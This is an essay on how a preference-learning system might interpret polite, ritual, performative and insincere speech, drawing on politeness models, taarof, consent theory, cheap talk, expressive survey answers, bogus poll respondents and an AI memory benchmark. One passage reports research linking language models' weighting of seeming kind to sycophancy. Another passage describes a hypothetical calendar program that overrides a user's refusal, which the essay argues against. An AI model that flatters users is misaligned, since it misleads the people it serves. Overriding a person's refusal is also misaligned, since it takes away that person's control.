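The first term is high if Bob can work out Ann's real opinion. The second is the poem's value in hearts, as Bob would infer it from her words, so it is high for praise whether or not the praise is true. The third is high if Bob concludes that Ann has a certain mixture of motives, $\phi$, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. The weights $\omega$ show how much she cares about each goal.

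If the poem was dreadful, Ann can be honest by saying "It was terrible" or kind by saying "It was amazing", but she can't be both. "It wasn't terrible" is neither very informative nor very flattering, but Bob's best explanation for it is that Ann cares about both honesty and kindness, so the third term favours that reply.

In a preregistered experiment, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 Americans what a speaker would say about someone's work. Participants saw the speaker's real opinion and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They then chose "It was" or "It wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the speaker thought the work was bad, participants chose "It wasn't" more often if she wanted to be both informative and kind than if she had only one of these goals.

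The full model explained 97% of the variance in people's choices. A version without the third goal, seeming to have the right mixture of motives, explained 92%, and only the full model reproduced the strong preference for phrases like "wasn't terrible" about the worst work. When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, the fitted weights were 0.36 for being informative, 0.11 for being kind and 0.54 for the third goal. The experimenters never mentioned appearances to participants, so the evidence for that goal comes entirely from how well the model fits.

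The menu of eight answers also made "wasn't terrible" look more important than it is. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) let people and language models answer in their own words. Only 527 of the 1,248 replies used this kind of verdict, and only 35 of those used a negation. A person answering freely can instead praise a specific part, such as the second verse.

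### Learning how polite someone is

Bob has to infer Ann's motives and her opinion together. *Talking with tact* tested an earlier model, in which speakers try to be both kind and informative, against the inferences that people make about speakers. A preference learner can use the same reasoning to interpret a person's next remark in light of their past ones.

Imagine a dinner guest who is equally likely to be frank or kind. A frank guest says "Lovely!" only about dishes they like, and a kind guest says it about everything. Guests like 60% of dishes. (The figures are invented, and real guests are less extreme.) After one "Lovely!", the host should put the probability that the guest liked the dish at

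$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

The remark also raises the probability that the guest is the kind sort, from 0.5 to 0.63. If the guest then says "Lovely!" about a second dish, the probability that they liked the first falls to 0.71, and the probability for the second is the same. If the guest praises every dish, the probability for each approaches its starting value of 0.6 as the number of dishes grows. But if the guest says that one dish was too salty, they must be frank, and the host can believe all the praise. A learner that discarded complaints as noise would therefore lose its best evidence about how to interpret compliments.

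### Are language models polite in the same way?

Zhao and Hawkins used the task from Yoon and colleagues' experiment to study how language models speak. GPT-4o's choices from the menu correlated with people's at 0.75, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.41. When replies were written freely, human judges preferred the models' to other people's 66% of the time. But the models still hedged and were indirect about good work, whereas people mostly switched to warm praise. Zhao and Hawkins warn that readers may take a model's hedged praise as more negative than the model was instructed to make it.

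Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the three-goal model to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By default, versions that reasoned before answering came across as more informative and less kind than versions that didn't. When prompted to make the listener feel good, the language models put a lot of weight on seeming kind and little on being informative or on how good the listener would think their work was. The researchers link this pattern to sycophancy. Such prompts changed the language models' behaviour more than the same goals changed people's.

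Both studies test how models phrase things, but a preference learner has to interpret what people say, and a model that can soften a verdict may not be able to recognize the verdict behind someone else's softened wording. The models' habits still matter to a learner, because if someone has a chatbot draft their emails, "I'm somewhat concerned" may reflect how the chatbot writes more than how worried the sender is.

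### Taarof

The speakers in Yoon and colleagues' model calculate the effect of each remark, but people use many polite phrases by convention, without calculation. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models polite speech as a mixture of calculation and convention. Conventions also differ between communities, which is one reason scholars disagree about how widely Brown and Levinson's theory applies. Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews this dispute in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*.

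In taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, people often don't mean their first offer or refusal. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time," but the passenger is expected to insist on paying. A guest who would love some tea is expected to decline it at first. Like routine thanks at a till, such formulas are weak evidence of what the speaker wants, because people say them whether or not they mean them.

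Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested five language models on 450 short role-plays set in Iran. Taarof was expected in 70% of them and out of place in the rest, as when a cooking instructor asks a student to taste a cake. The researchers also gave 30 of the role-plays to 33 people, 11 from each of three groups. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the models' replies fitted the expected behaviour, and its verdicts matched human judgements on 94% of a small sample.

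| | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 81.8% | 90.9% |

A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but where taarof was expected, only 41.7% of its replies were right. Models typically thanked the other person warmly and accepted the offer.

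Translating the role-plays into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33 points. The English versions had already stated that the scene was in Iran, and removing that statement made little difference to the larger models. They evidently had some relevant knowledge that they used when the role-play was in Persian, but not when they were only told it was set in Iran. After Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies, its score on new role-plays where taarof was expected rose from 37.2% to 79.5%. Its score also improved slightly where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

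All five models are now old. *TARAZ* (2026) evaluated 15 models on Persian culture, but its short-answer questions are a poor test of how a model would respond to the taxi driver. The older models' taarof scores also mostly measure how well they use taarof themselves. Only about a quarter of the role-plays tested whether a model could recognise and respond to someone else's taarof, which is the skill a preference learner needs most.

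### When "no" might mean no

A learner that has mastered taarof can mistake a real refusal for a formality, which is a worse mistake than a learner that has never heard of taarof would make. In one of the role-plays, a guest has declined chocolate several times because they are full, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer. Just try one piece." The guest is expected to accept out of respect, even without meaning to eat it. One non-Iranian participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!" This reply broke the rules of taarof but accurately described the guest's wishes. A learner that read the expected reply would record that the guest wanted chocolate.

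In another role-play, a boss proposes sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood, and the employee is expected not to mention the allergy at first. A program that booked dinner based on the employee's polite answer would miss the allergy.

Repeated refusals help to distinguish people who don't want something from those who are only being polite. Suppose a host offers tea up to three times, stopping if the guest accepts, and 30% of guests really don't want any. That figure and the others in the table are invented.

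| Offer | Probability that a guest who wants tea refuses | Probability that a guest who doesn't want tea refuses | Probability, after this refusal, that the guest doesn't want tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The first refusal is almost no evidence that a guest doesn't want tea, and the third is strong evidence. But a host who keeps insisting gets more acceptances that are less reliable, because some guests give in. On these figures, 3% of guests who accept the second offer don't want the tea, compared with 14% of those who accept the third.

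The learner also has to separate what it believes from what it does. After one refusal, it can reasonably put the probability that the guest wants tea at 0.68 and still not pour any. Pouring makes sense only if forcing tea on a guest who doesn't want it is less than about twice as bad as failing to serve one who does. That may be true of tea, but it isn't true of a loan, a lift home from a stranger or a medical procedure, where a refusal can also bind the listener whatever the speaker secretly wants. In such cases the learner should act on the "no", even if it thinks the speaker was probably just being polite.

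A learner should not guess from a name or accent that someone's refusals are ritual. Nearly a fifth of the native speakers' replies departed from the expected taarof, and heritage speakers followed it much less consistently. Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend letting users choose whether a system adapts to their culture. What the person did after earlier refusals is better evidence than their nationality.

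When a mistake would do little harm, the learner can leave the offer open, for example by putting the teapot within reach and saying nothing more. For something like the sushi dinner, it can ask in a way that threatens nobody's face. A form that asks the whole team about allergies before anyone has suggested a restaurant lets the employee mention seafood without contradicting the boss.

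## What do promises, consent and statements made for an audience show?

Suppose a minister says on live television, "I resign, because I can't defend this policy." The statement is performative in Austin's sense because saying "I resign" gives up the job. It may also be performative in the everyday sense of "done for show", as in "performative outrage", if the minister chose to resign on television for the effect on viewers.

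Both parts of the sentence can mislead someone trying to learn what the minister wants. The resignation takes effect whether the minister is relieved or heartbroken, so it needn't reveal either feeling. "I can't defend this policy" is an assertion, and it may be an audience-directed statement, one made mainly to affect how listeners see the speaker. A minister who expects to be sacked has a good reason to say it beforehand, whether or not it is true.

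### Words that change what people owe one another

Saying "I promise to drive you to the airport" creates an obligation to give the hearer a lift, and saying "You can park on my drive" gives a neighbour a permission they didn't have before. Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a normative power. *Who believes in robust normative powers?* (2026) limits the term to creating, changing or cancelling obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Requests fall outside it because they only give the hearer a reason to act. For example, a colleague who asks for a shift swap doesn't oblige the hearer to agree, but a manager with authority over the rota can create an obligation to work.

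The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a normative power, such as the power to promise, works "normatively" and not "causally". Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, suggests this could be understood to mean that making a promise is part of what it is to be obliged, not an earlier event that causes the obligation. Similarly, trapping the king in chess doesn't cause checkmate, because trapping the king is what checkmate is.

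*Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* quotes Raz's 1986 definition, under which people consent by doing something in the belief that it will change another person's normative situation, that it will do so because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. The definition doesn't require them to want what they consent to, or even to aim to bind themselves. In an example from Raz, a notice tells everyone entering a park to follow certain rules. Visitors typically go in to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation, but under this definition they can still consent to the rules.

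Reluctant consent is still consent. A woman might let her neighbour's builders put scaffolding on her drive for a month, though she would much rather they didn't, because she wants to stay on good terms with the neighbour. Her "yes" gives the builders permission to use the drive. As evidence of what she values, it shows only that she preferred agreeing to refusing, given the harm she thought a refusal would do to that relationship.

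A promise can even be evidence that the speaker dislikes the thing promised, because people seldom need to promise what they would happily do anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of people who enjoy visiting their aunt promise a sister that they will go on Sunday, and 20% of people who dread the visits do. Hearing the promise then quadruples the odds that the speaker dreads the visits rather than enjoys them. The speaker may still care a good deal about the sister, or about keeping their word, and turning up on Sunday would be evidence of that.

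A threat or a lie can invalidate consent, and *Normative Uncertainty and Normative Powers* raises the harder case of someone who agrees only because of background injustice. A cleaner might accept unpaid overtime because every employer in town demands it. The agreement is very weak evidence of what the cleaner wants, and it is doubtful whether it gives the employer the right to the extra hours.

### Is a refusal evidence or a decision?

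A learner could treat every order and refusal as information about what the speaker wants, and then do whatever seems likely to please them. For example, a program that manages a woman's calendar might estimate, from the behaviour of similar users, a 99% chance that she would like to share it with her team. When asked, she says no. If people who wouldn't like sharing are twenty times as likely to refuse as people who would, the odds that she would like it fall from 99:1 to 99:20, a probability of 0.83. A program that treated her refusal only as evidence might well share the calendar anyway.

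That result is hard to accept because the calendar is hers. In *The possibility of consent*, Owens (2011) separates the power of consent from the significance of choice and argues that people have an interest in controlling their own rights and obligations and those of the people around them. The calendar program frustrates that interest even if it has guessed her tastes correctly. In *Normative Powers (revised)*, Raz (2019) likewise connects normative powers with the values that justify having them. If being able to refuse matters partly because it gives people control, a refusal that any sufficiently confident listener could override would be of little use. Treating refusals as decisions also has a practical benefit, because a learner may be very confident in a badly mistaken picture of someone.

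But people can give orders based on false assumptions. A student who says "Delete the old thesis folder" may wrongly believe there is another copy, and a learner that treated the order as final would destroy something the student badly wants to keep. Some orders also come from people with no authority to give them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes authority in the normative sense from *de facto* authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey, many because they think its authority is normative. A house guest may sound commanding when telling a door system to unlock the study, but has no right to decide who goes in.

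A learner therefore needs evidence of whether someone has made a decision, what it covers and whether it was theirs to make. Once those points are clear, a refusal should normally settle what the learner may do, so the program should keep the calendar private even if the woman would probably enjoy sharing it.

A learner has less reason to obey an order at once than a refusal. Respecting a mistaken refusal usually leaves things as they were, and the person can still agree later, but carrying out a mistaken order may do permanent damage. If a student orders the learner to delete a folder that has no other copy, the learner can tell the student so and leave the folder alone until the student replies. This respects the student's authority better than deleting the folder immediately or quietly deciding never to delete it.

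### When is talk informative if it costs nothing?

A statement made for an audience creates no obligation that listeners can hold the speaker to. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can still be informative, to a degree that depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

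Their model can describe a manager sharing out free weekends. Employees' needs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the manager wants to treat each employee according to their need. Each employee wants the manager to treat them as 1 point needier than they are. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what they want.

Exact reports can't work here because an employee with a need of 5 would say 6, the manager would learn to subtract a point, and the employee would then say 7. Rough reports can work if, for example, employees below 3 say "I don't mind weekends" and the others say "My weekends matter to me." The manager responds to the average need in each group, 1.5 or 6.5. An employee at exactly 3 wants to be treated as a 4, which is equally far from both averages, so nobody gains by using the other group's sentence.

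If employees wanted to seem 2.5 points needier, even these two sentences would become uninformative, and the manager should ignore them. If employees wanted only what the manager thought fair, they could report their needs exactly. Shared interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it, because speakers have no reason to choose their words carefully for a listener who ignores them.

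A preference learner can account for what the speaker stands to gain from the listener's response. Someone telling a music service "I can't stand jazz" wants it to have accurate information, while someone telling an insurer how much a lost ring meant to them may want to exaggerate.

### Statements that cost something

If interests conflict, a listener can look for costly signals, which are actions or statements that people without the trait in question wouldn't find worth imitating. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why a signal must be not just hard to send, but harder, relative to its benefits, for people who lack the trait.

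Take a town where volunteers clear rubbish from the river on Saturdays, and where a reputation for caring about the river is worth £30 to anybody. After allowing for the satisfaction of a clean river, a morning's work costs people who care about it £10 and costs other people £50. Only those who care turn up, so volunteering is excellent evidence. Now suppose that a local university starts favouring applicants who have volunteered, and that applicants value this advantage at £500. Both kinds of applicant turn up, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1, although the work is as wet and cold as before. (The sums are invented.)

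Words, like actions, can be stronger evidence of what a person values when they carry a risk for the speaker. A shopkeeper who puts up a poster for an unpopular party may lose customers, so the poster is better evidence of support than the same opinion shared privately with a fellow member. A promise is also riskier for someone who doesn't mean to keep it, because the hearer will have a right to complain when it is broken.

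### Saying what other people want to hear

Social pressure from an audience can also lead people to misrepresent what they want. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He was especially interested in how it can cause whole societies to misjudge their own opinions, and how public support for a government can collapse with little warning.

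The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose an office of ten people has drinks every Friday that feel compulsory. Nine dislike the drinks, but only one says so. Of the other eight, two would speak up once two colleagues had done so, and the remaining six would need three, four, five, six, seven and eight colleagues to go first, so nobody joins the first complainer. Then one of the two who needed two colleagues to go first has a bad week and becomes willing to speak after just one. That second complaint prompts a third, then a fourth, until all nine have complained, even though their private opinions have hardly changed.

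In such an office, praise for the drinks is very weak evidence that someone likes them. If 90% of people who like the drinks praise them, and 80% of people who don't like them do too, praise is only about 1.1 times as likely from someone who likes them. A complaint is much more informative. If 10% of those who dislike the drinks complain openly and only 1% of those who like them do, a complaint is 10 times as likely from someone who dislikes them. A learner that simply counted statements for and against would badly misjudge the office's preferences, and would probably learn more from an anonymous vote than from a year of messages.

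### Cheering

Some people say things they don't believe even when no one is pressuring them to. *Professing and Cheering*, by Yudkowsky, describes a panel on whether science and religion are compatible. One panellist, a pagan, explained at length that a primordial cow licked a god into existence, and that the god's descendants made the Earth from a giant's corpse. She plainly knew enough science to find this absurd. Yudkowsky was struck by her air of pride, and by how little she tried to convince the audience or even herself.

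Yudkowsky thinks she was cheering for paganism, like a football fan holding up a "Go Blues" banner, which doesn't have to be convincing. On this account, the story's absurdity was useful to her because a more plausible version would have been a weaker show of support. The absurdity may also have made the story a costly signal, since telling it to people who respect science risks the speaker's reputation, and someone with only a mild interest in paganism would hesitate to do that.

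Yudkowsky was guessing at one stranger's motives, and she may have meant the myth as a metaphor or enjoyed provoking the room. Political scientists have used surveys to test the idea of cheering more systematically. They call it expressive responding, which means giving a survey answer to show loyalty or feeling rather than to report a belief. Graham and Huber (2022) found in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions* that most respondents get some expressive benefit from answering, and that this benefit seems to come more from internal motives than from a wish to be heard.

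### Paying people to stop cheering

American Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to questions of fact, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked how much of the gap was cheering. In their model, the value of giving answer $r$ is

$$U(r) = (1 + I)\,p(r) + c\,e(r)$$

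Here $p(r)$ is how likely the respondent thinks the answer is to be correct, $I$ is the payment for a correct answer, and $c$ is how much the respondent enjoys cheering. $e(r)$ is 1 if the answer flatters the respondent's party and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the bracket stands for the value of honesty.

Suppose a Democrat thinks the answer that flatters Democrats has a 30% chance of being right and the other answer 70%, and that $c$ is 0.5. Without payment, cheering is worth 0.8 and the honest answer 0.7, so the Democrat cheers. With a payment $I$ of 1, cheering is worth 1.1 and the honest answer 1.4, so the Democrat answers honestly. But a Democrat who has no idea which answer is right will cheer whatever the payment, because switching answers wouldn't improve the chance of earning it. A guaranteed payment for saying "don't know" can persuade such people to give that answer, provided they don't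 enjoy cheering too much.

Bullock and colleagues ran one experiment in 2008, with 419 Democrats and Republicans, and another in 2012, with 795. In 2008 each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, which they estimated was worth roughly 17 cents a question. In 2012 they paid between 10 cents and $1 for a correct answer, and offered some participants a fifth to a third of that amount for "don't know". The table gives the average gap between the parties as a share of the answer scale.

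| What the experimenters rewarded | Gap in 2008 | Gap in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 11.8% | 14.5% |
| Correct answers | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Correct answers and "don't know" | – | 2.8% |

Rewarding correct answers shrank the partisan gap by about 55% in 2008 and 60% in 2012, and also rewarding "don't know" shrank it by about 80%. When Bullock and colleagues offered money for "don't know", participants chose it 48% of the time, giving up the chance to cheer for their party and the chance of a larger payment.

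Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, found a similar effect for forecasts. They asked Americans to forecast inflation over the coming year, in September 2024 and again in March 2025, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Among participants paid a flat fee, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% to 11.62%, while Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%, which would mean falling prices. Other participants could earn up to $10 for accurate forecasts, paid a year later. This incentive reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%.

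Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement was cheap talk. By this they mean insincere answers that carry no penalty, a narrower meaning than Crawford and Sobel's, which includes honest talk. But money may also have made participants think harder, so those who changed their answers weren't necessarily cheering before. Someone could sincerely answer "12%" without much thought, then change their mind after stopping to remember recent prices because $10 was at stake.

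### How much of it is really insincere?

Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that the evidence for insincerity is limited. They point out that the 2008 and 2012 experiments mostly avoided the facts that partisans fight about, which is why the gaps were small even without payment. Later studies by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar asked about bitter disputes such as illegal voting and the scientific consensus on climate change. Many of the gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment cut the gaps by only about a third. Payment didn't reduce the gaps on questions about COVID-19 at all.

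They also object to the role of "don't know" answers in the 2012 result. Participants who weren't paid for accuracy couldn't choose "don't know", so an unsure Republican might have sincerely guessed that a Republican president had done well. If the same person accepted payment for answering "don't know", the gap between the parties would shrink even though nobody had been insincere. Payments also didn't make answers more accurate in Bullock and colleagues' data. This counts against the idea that people know the truth and hide it, but doesn't rule it out, since members of both parties could privately share the same mistake.

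Some partisans do cheer for their side when they answer surveys. Malka and Adelman describe a study in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017 and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's clearly was, but 15% of Trump voters picked Trump's, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Most Trump voters didn't cheer, even though the question made it easy to.

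Studies of political rumours have found less expressive answering. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers to questions such as whether Obama is a Muslim, and found that such answers were uncommon. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, studied people who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election. They asked some participants to be honest, gave others a chance to express related feelings separately, and used a method that concealed individual answers. None of their five tests of this kind found any sign of insincerity.

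Graham and Yair let people bet on events because, if paid for correct answers, people who distrust researchers might say what they expect the researchers to think. The bets suggest that about 80% of the Republicans who predicted in November 2020 that Trump would overturn the result meant it. In July 2021, the figure was over 90% for those who predicted that evidence of fraud would return Trump to office. People could be sincere without being certain, since about half of those who said the election had been stolen were confident of it and the other half only thought it probable.

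Graham's next experiment bears directly on the inflation result. More than 2,800 Americans predicted economic figures that the government had not yet published (Dolan, 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations when there was no bonus. With a $2 bonus for a correct prediction, the gap was 0.38 standard deviations, but the difference between the two gaps was too small to distinguish from chance. People offered the bonus spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but still disagreed along party lines.

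Graham ran this experiment within weeks of Rholes and Wabitsch's second survey, so a change in the political mood probably doesn't explain the difference. Rholes and Wabitsch paid people for close forecasts a year ahead, while Graham paid for exact predictions of figures due soon and also asked about growth and unemployment. It isn't clear which of these differences matters. Across 44 American studies, attempts to discourage expressive answers reduced partisan gaps by about a quarter on average, so the reductions of 55% to 80% are much larger than usual.

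### There is no answer key for values

All these experiments concern beliefs about facts or predictions. A researcher can pay for a correct answer about unemployment because an official figure exists to check it against, but no such figure exists for how much someone values honesty or equality. Bullock and colleagues speculated that people might cheer when reporting attitudes too. Malka and Adelman reply that nobody has produced convincing evidence of insincerity in partisans' attitudes on prominent issues. Such evidence would be hard to get, partly because researchers have no record of people's true attitudes to compare with the ones they report.

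Graham and Yair used list experiments, in which researchers show one group four statements and ask how many they agree with, without asking which. A second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would be unhappy if my child married a foreigner." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the extra statement. This method works for values as well as facts, but it gives only the share of a group who agree. A learner could use that share as a prior, but still wouldn't know what any one person thinks.

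The other method deals with people who use a question to express something it didn't ask about. Graham and Yair give the example of a diner who enjoyed the food but had terrible service. If the restaurant asks only about the food, the diner may mark it down to punish the waiter. Adding a question about the service lets the diner complain about it separately. A preference learner that collects only a single star rating has the same problem. If someone gives a noodle order a low rating because the courier was late, the learner may infer that they dislike noodles.

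### Loyalty

Cheering is poor evidence about the economy but good evidence about whom the speaker supports. In a 2008 experiment, Bullock and colleagues compared participants' answers to factual questions with their voting plans. Without an incentive, participants whose answers were one standard deviation more favourable to Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for Obama. With the incentive, the difference was 13 points.

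Bullock and colleagues treat the difference as a distortion, because cheering makes beliefs about the economy look more closely connected to voting than they are. Malka and Adelman argue nearly the opposite, that unpaid answers reflect the motives people act on. Outside a survey, they point out, nobody pays voters for being right about unemployment, and friends may punish them for disloyalty. A learner should prefer the paid answer for finding out what someone believes about unemployment and the unpaid one for predicting which side they will take.

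People cheering for their party may care little about the specific claims they make. Malka and Adelman describe experiments in which partisans accepted unwelcome economic news but then changed their minds about whether the president was responsible for the economy. A learner that stored each claim as a separate conviction would have to keep revising its record, even though the speaker's loyalty stayed the same. The learner would also be wrong to assume that a loyal supporter agrees with all of the party's policies, since the supporter may never have heard of some of them.

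Loyalty can itself be a value, if the person cares about it in a lasting way. Someone who borrows a scarf and shouts "Go Blues" at a cup final may just be enjoying the afternoon, but someone who renews their season ticket after the Blues have been relegated twice, and still insists they are the best team in the country, clearly cares about the Blues, even though they are wrong about how good the team is. They may also value loyalty in general, and think less of people who changed teams. Cheering for the Blues won't show whether they do, but how they treat an old friend who has become unpopular might.

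## What goes wrong when every sentence is read as sincere?

A program that took the loyal Blues supporter at their word would record a mistaken opinion about football and miss the loyalty. Reading other sentences as sincere causes different errors, depending on how the words differ from what the speaker thinks.

| Error | What someone says | What a literal reader records | What is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
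| Reversed direction | "I love sleeping in airports." | Enjoys overnight stopovers | Hates them |
| Inflated strength | "I'd die without my morning coffee." | Needs coffee to survive | Likes coffee a lot |
| Mood stored as a trait | "I can't stand people today." | Dislikes company | Has had a bad day |
| Wrong owner | "Charity is for fools", as a line for a villain | Opposes charity | Is writing a novel |
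| Answer given for a reward or for fun | "Yes, I have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine." | Works in the navy | Wants to finish the survey |

The airport sentence is an example from the form Oprea and Magdy used to collect sarcastic tweets. The form also shows a tweet that calls staring into the fridge without ever choosing anything "a cool way to diet". Its writer explained that they were making fun of their own indecision, not talking about a real diet. A literal reader would wrongly conclude that the writer is dieting, and a reader who simply reversed the sentence would wrongly conclude that the writer disapproves of diets.

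Exaggeration usually shows correctly whether a person is for or against something, so it does most harm when a learner has to rank things. Someone might say "I'd die without my morning coffee" and, in the same conversation, "I should have my inhaler with me." A program that judged importance by the strength of the wording would rank the coffee above the inhaler.

If a summary drops a word such as "today", a mood can be mistaken for a trait. Attributing a view to the wrong person is also a common error with written text, because people often paste in other people's words. A user who gives a chatbot their manager's email and asks for a shorter version hasn't adopted the manager's views on punctuality.

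### Why doesn't more data fix this?

Averaging removes errors that are equally likely to go in either direction, but the errors from reading every sentence as sincere mostly lean one way. People praise ironically more often than they blame ironically, so a literal reader concludes that they like things they hate. Exaggeration makes feelings look stronger than they are. People also vent about work on bad days but seldom mention the tolerable ones.

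In the early-meetings example, which uses invented figures, 300 of every 1,000 staff like early meetings, and 60 of them say so. Of the 700 who don't, 77 say "I love early meetings" in irony or out of politeness. A program that reads every statement as sincere counts 137 people as fans and is wrong about 77 of them. In a company ten times the size, it would count 1,370 and be wrong about 770, so the extra data would increase its confidence but not its accuracy.

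Even random answers can push an estimate in one direction. Suppose a share $b$ of the people answering a yes-or-no question pay no attention and say yes with probability $q$, while a share $p$ of the others truthfully say yes. However many people answer, the result approaches

$$(1-b)\,p + b\,q$$

If 10% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, an opinion that 40% of people hold appears to be held by 41%, which hardly matters, but one that 3% hold appears to be held by 7.7%, more than double the true figure.

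### Submarine licences and Holocaust denial

Many online polls are "opt-in", meaning that people sign up through advertisements or email lists, usually for small rewards. Some of these people, known as bogus respondents, click through as many surveys as they can without trying to answer truthfully. In a test in February 2022, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Of those who said they were under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, though the true share in both groups rounds to zero. Many of these people were probably neither young nor Hispanic, since claiming to belong to a group that researchers want to reach can help someone qualify for a survey.

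The same problem had more serious consequences in December 2023, when an opt-in poll by *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth." The figure made international news. The following month, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 adults the question in the same wording, using its own panel, which it recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. The opt-in poll had also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% on Pew's panel.

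YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, accepted that something had gone wrong. According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, YouGov found that it had relaxed its standards to get enough respondents under 30, and that it should have excluded about half of that group. If that half was bogus and the rest answered like Pew's panel, only 37% of the bogus half needed to agree to produce the headline figure of 20%. Surveying ten times as many people from the same source would have given roughly the same figure, with a smaller margin of error.

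Some people give false answers for amusement. Undark describes research in which teenagers falsely told national health surveys that they were blind, belonged to a gang or had been pregnant several times. The political scientist Sunshine Hillygus studied polls on conspiracy theories with Jesse Lopez, and classed as trolls more than half of the people who claimed to believe the theories. That work was unpublished when the article appeared. Rare and shocking answers are the most fun to give, so jokers inflate the count of rare answers, as people rushing for a gift card also do.

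### Removing the bogus answers

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, used a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024 to test three ways of screening out bogus respondents. The first was to ask trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had) or used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist (6%). The second was a commercial system that checks people before a survey starts. The third was to ask for a name and address and keep only respondents who matched a national file of registered voters.

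| | No screening | Trap questions | Commercial system | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave an irrelevant or nonsensical written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average advantage of the answer shown first, in percentage points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Matching against the voter file made two of the three problems worse because it removed mostly genuine people. About half of the respondents refused to give their name and address, so the method dropped them. But only 3% of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents evidently gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else.

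Screening also made the survey's estimate of the 2024 presidential vote less accurate. Before screening, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were tied on 48%, which was right for Harris and two points too low for Trump. After screening, Harris led by between 3 and 7 points, depending on the method. Mercer explains that the sample contained too many genuine Harris supporters, while bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for Trump. The bogus respondents probably weren't Republicans. The same sort of respondent favoured Joe Biden in an earlier study that asked about the 2020 election, so they may just pick whoever won. The two errors had largely cancelled out by luck until screening removed one of them. A learner that filters out insincere statements should therefore check its results against something other than the number of statements it has removed.

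### False memories in AI assistants

An AI assistant that keeps notes about its users can act on a misread joke for months. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a benchmark of 3,065 long series of conversations, all generated by language models. Its instructions for extracting memories forbid storing the literal content of obvious jokes, sarcasm, venting or exaggeration. For example, "My boss is a vampire" must not be stored as a fact about the boss, and "My son is such a pig" can become, at most, a note that the user was frustrated with their son's recent behaviour. The rule that "one emotion is not a personality" also forbids storing moods as traits.

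These instructions are for the model that drafts the benchmark's reference answers, which human reviewers then check. The extraction prompts that Tao and colleagues print for the models under test don't contain the rule about jokes, and none of the benchmark's scores separates misread jokes from other mistakes. The rule is sensible, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often models follow it.

It does suggest that a false memory could be hard to remove. The models had to update a set of stored memories after each new conversation. On average, 84% of open-weight models' deletions were wrong, as were 78% of proprietary models' deletions. If a user says "I was joking about the boss", the assistant may delete a different memory.

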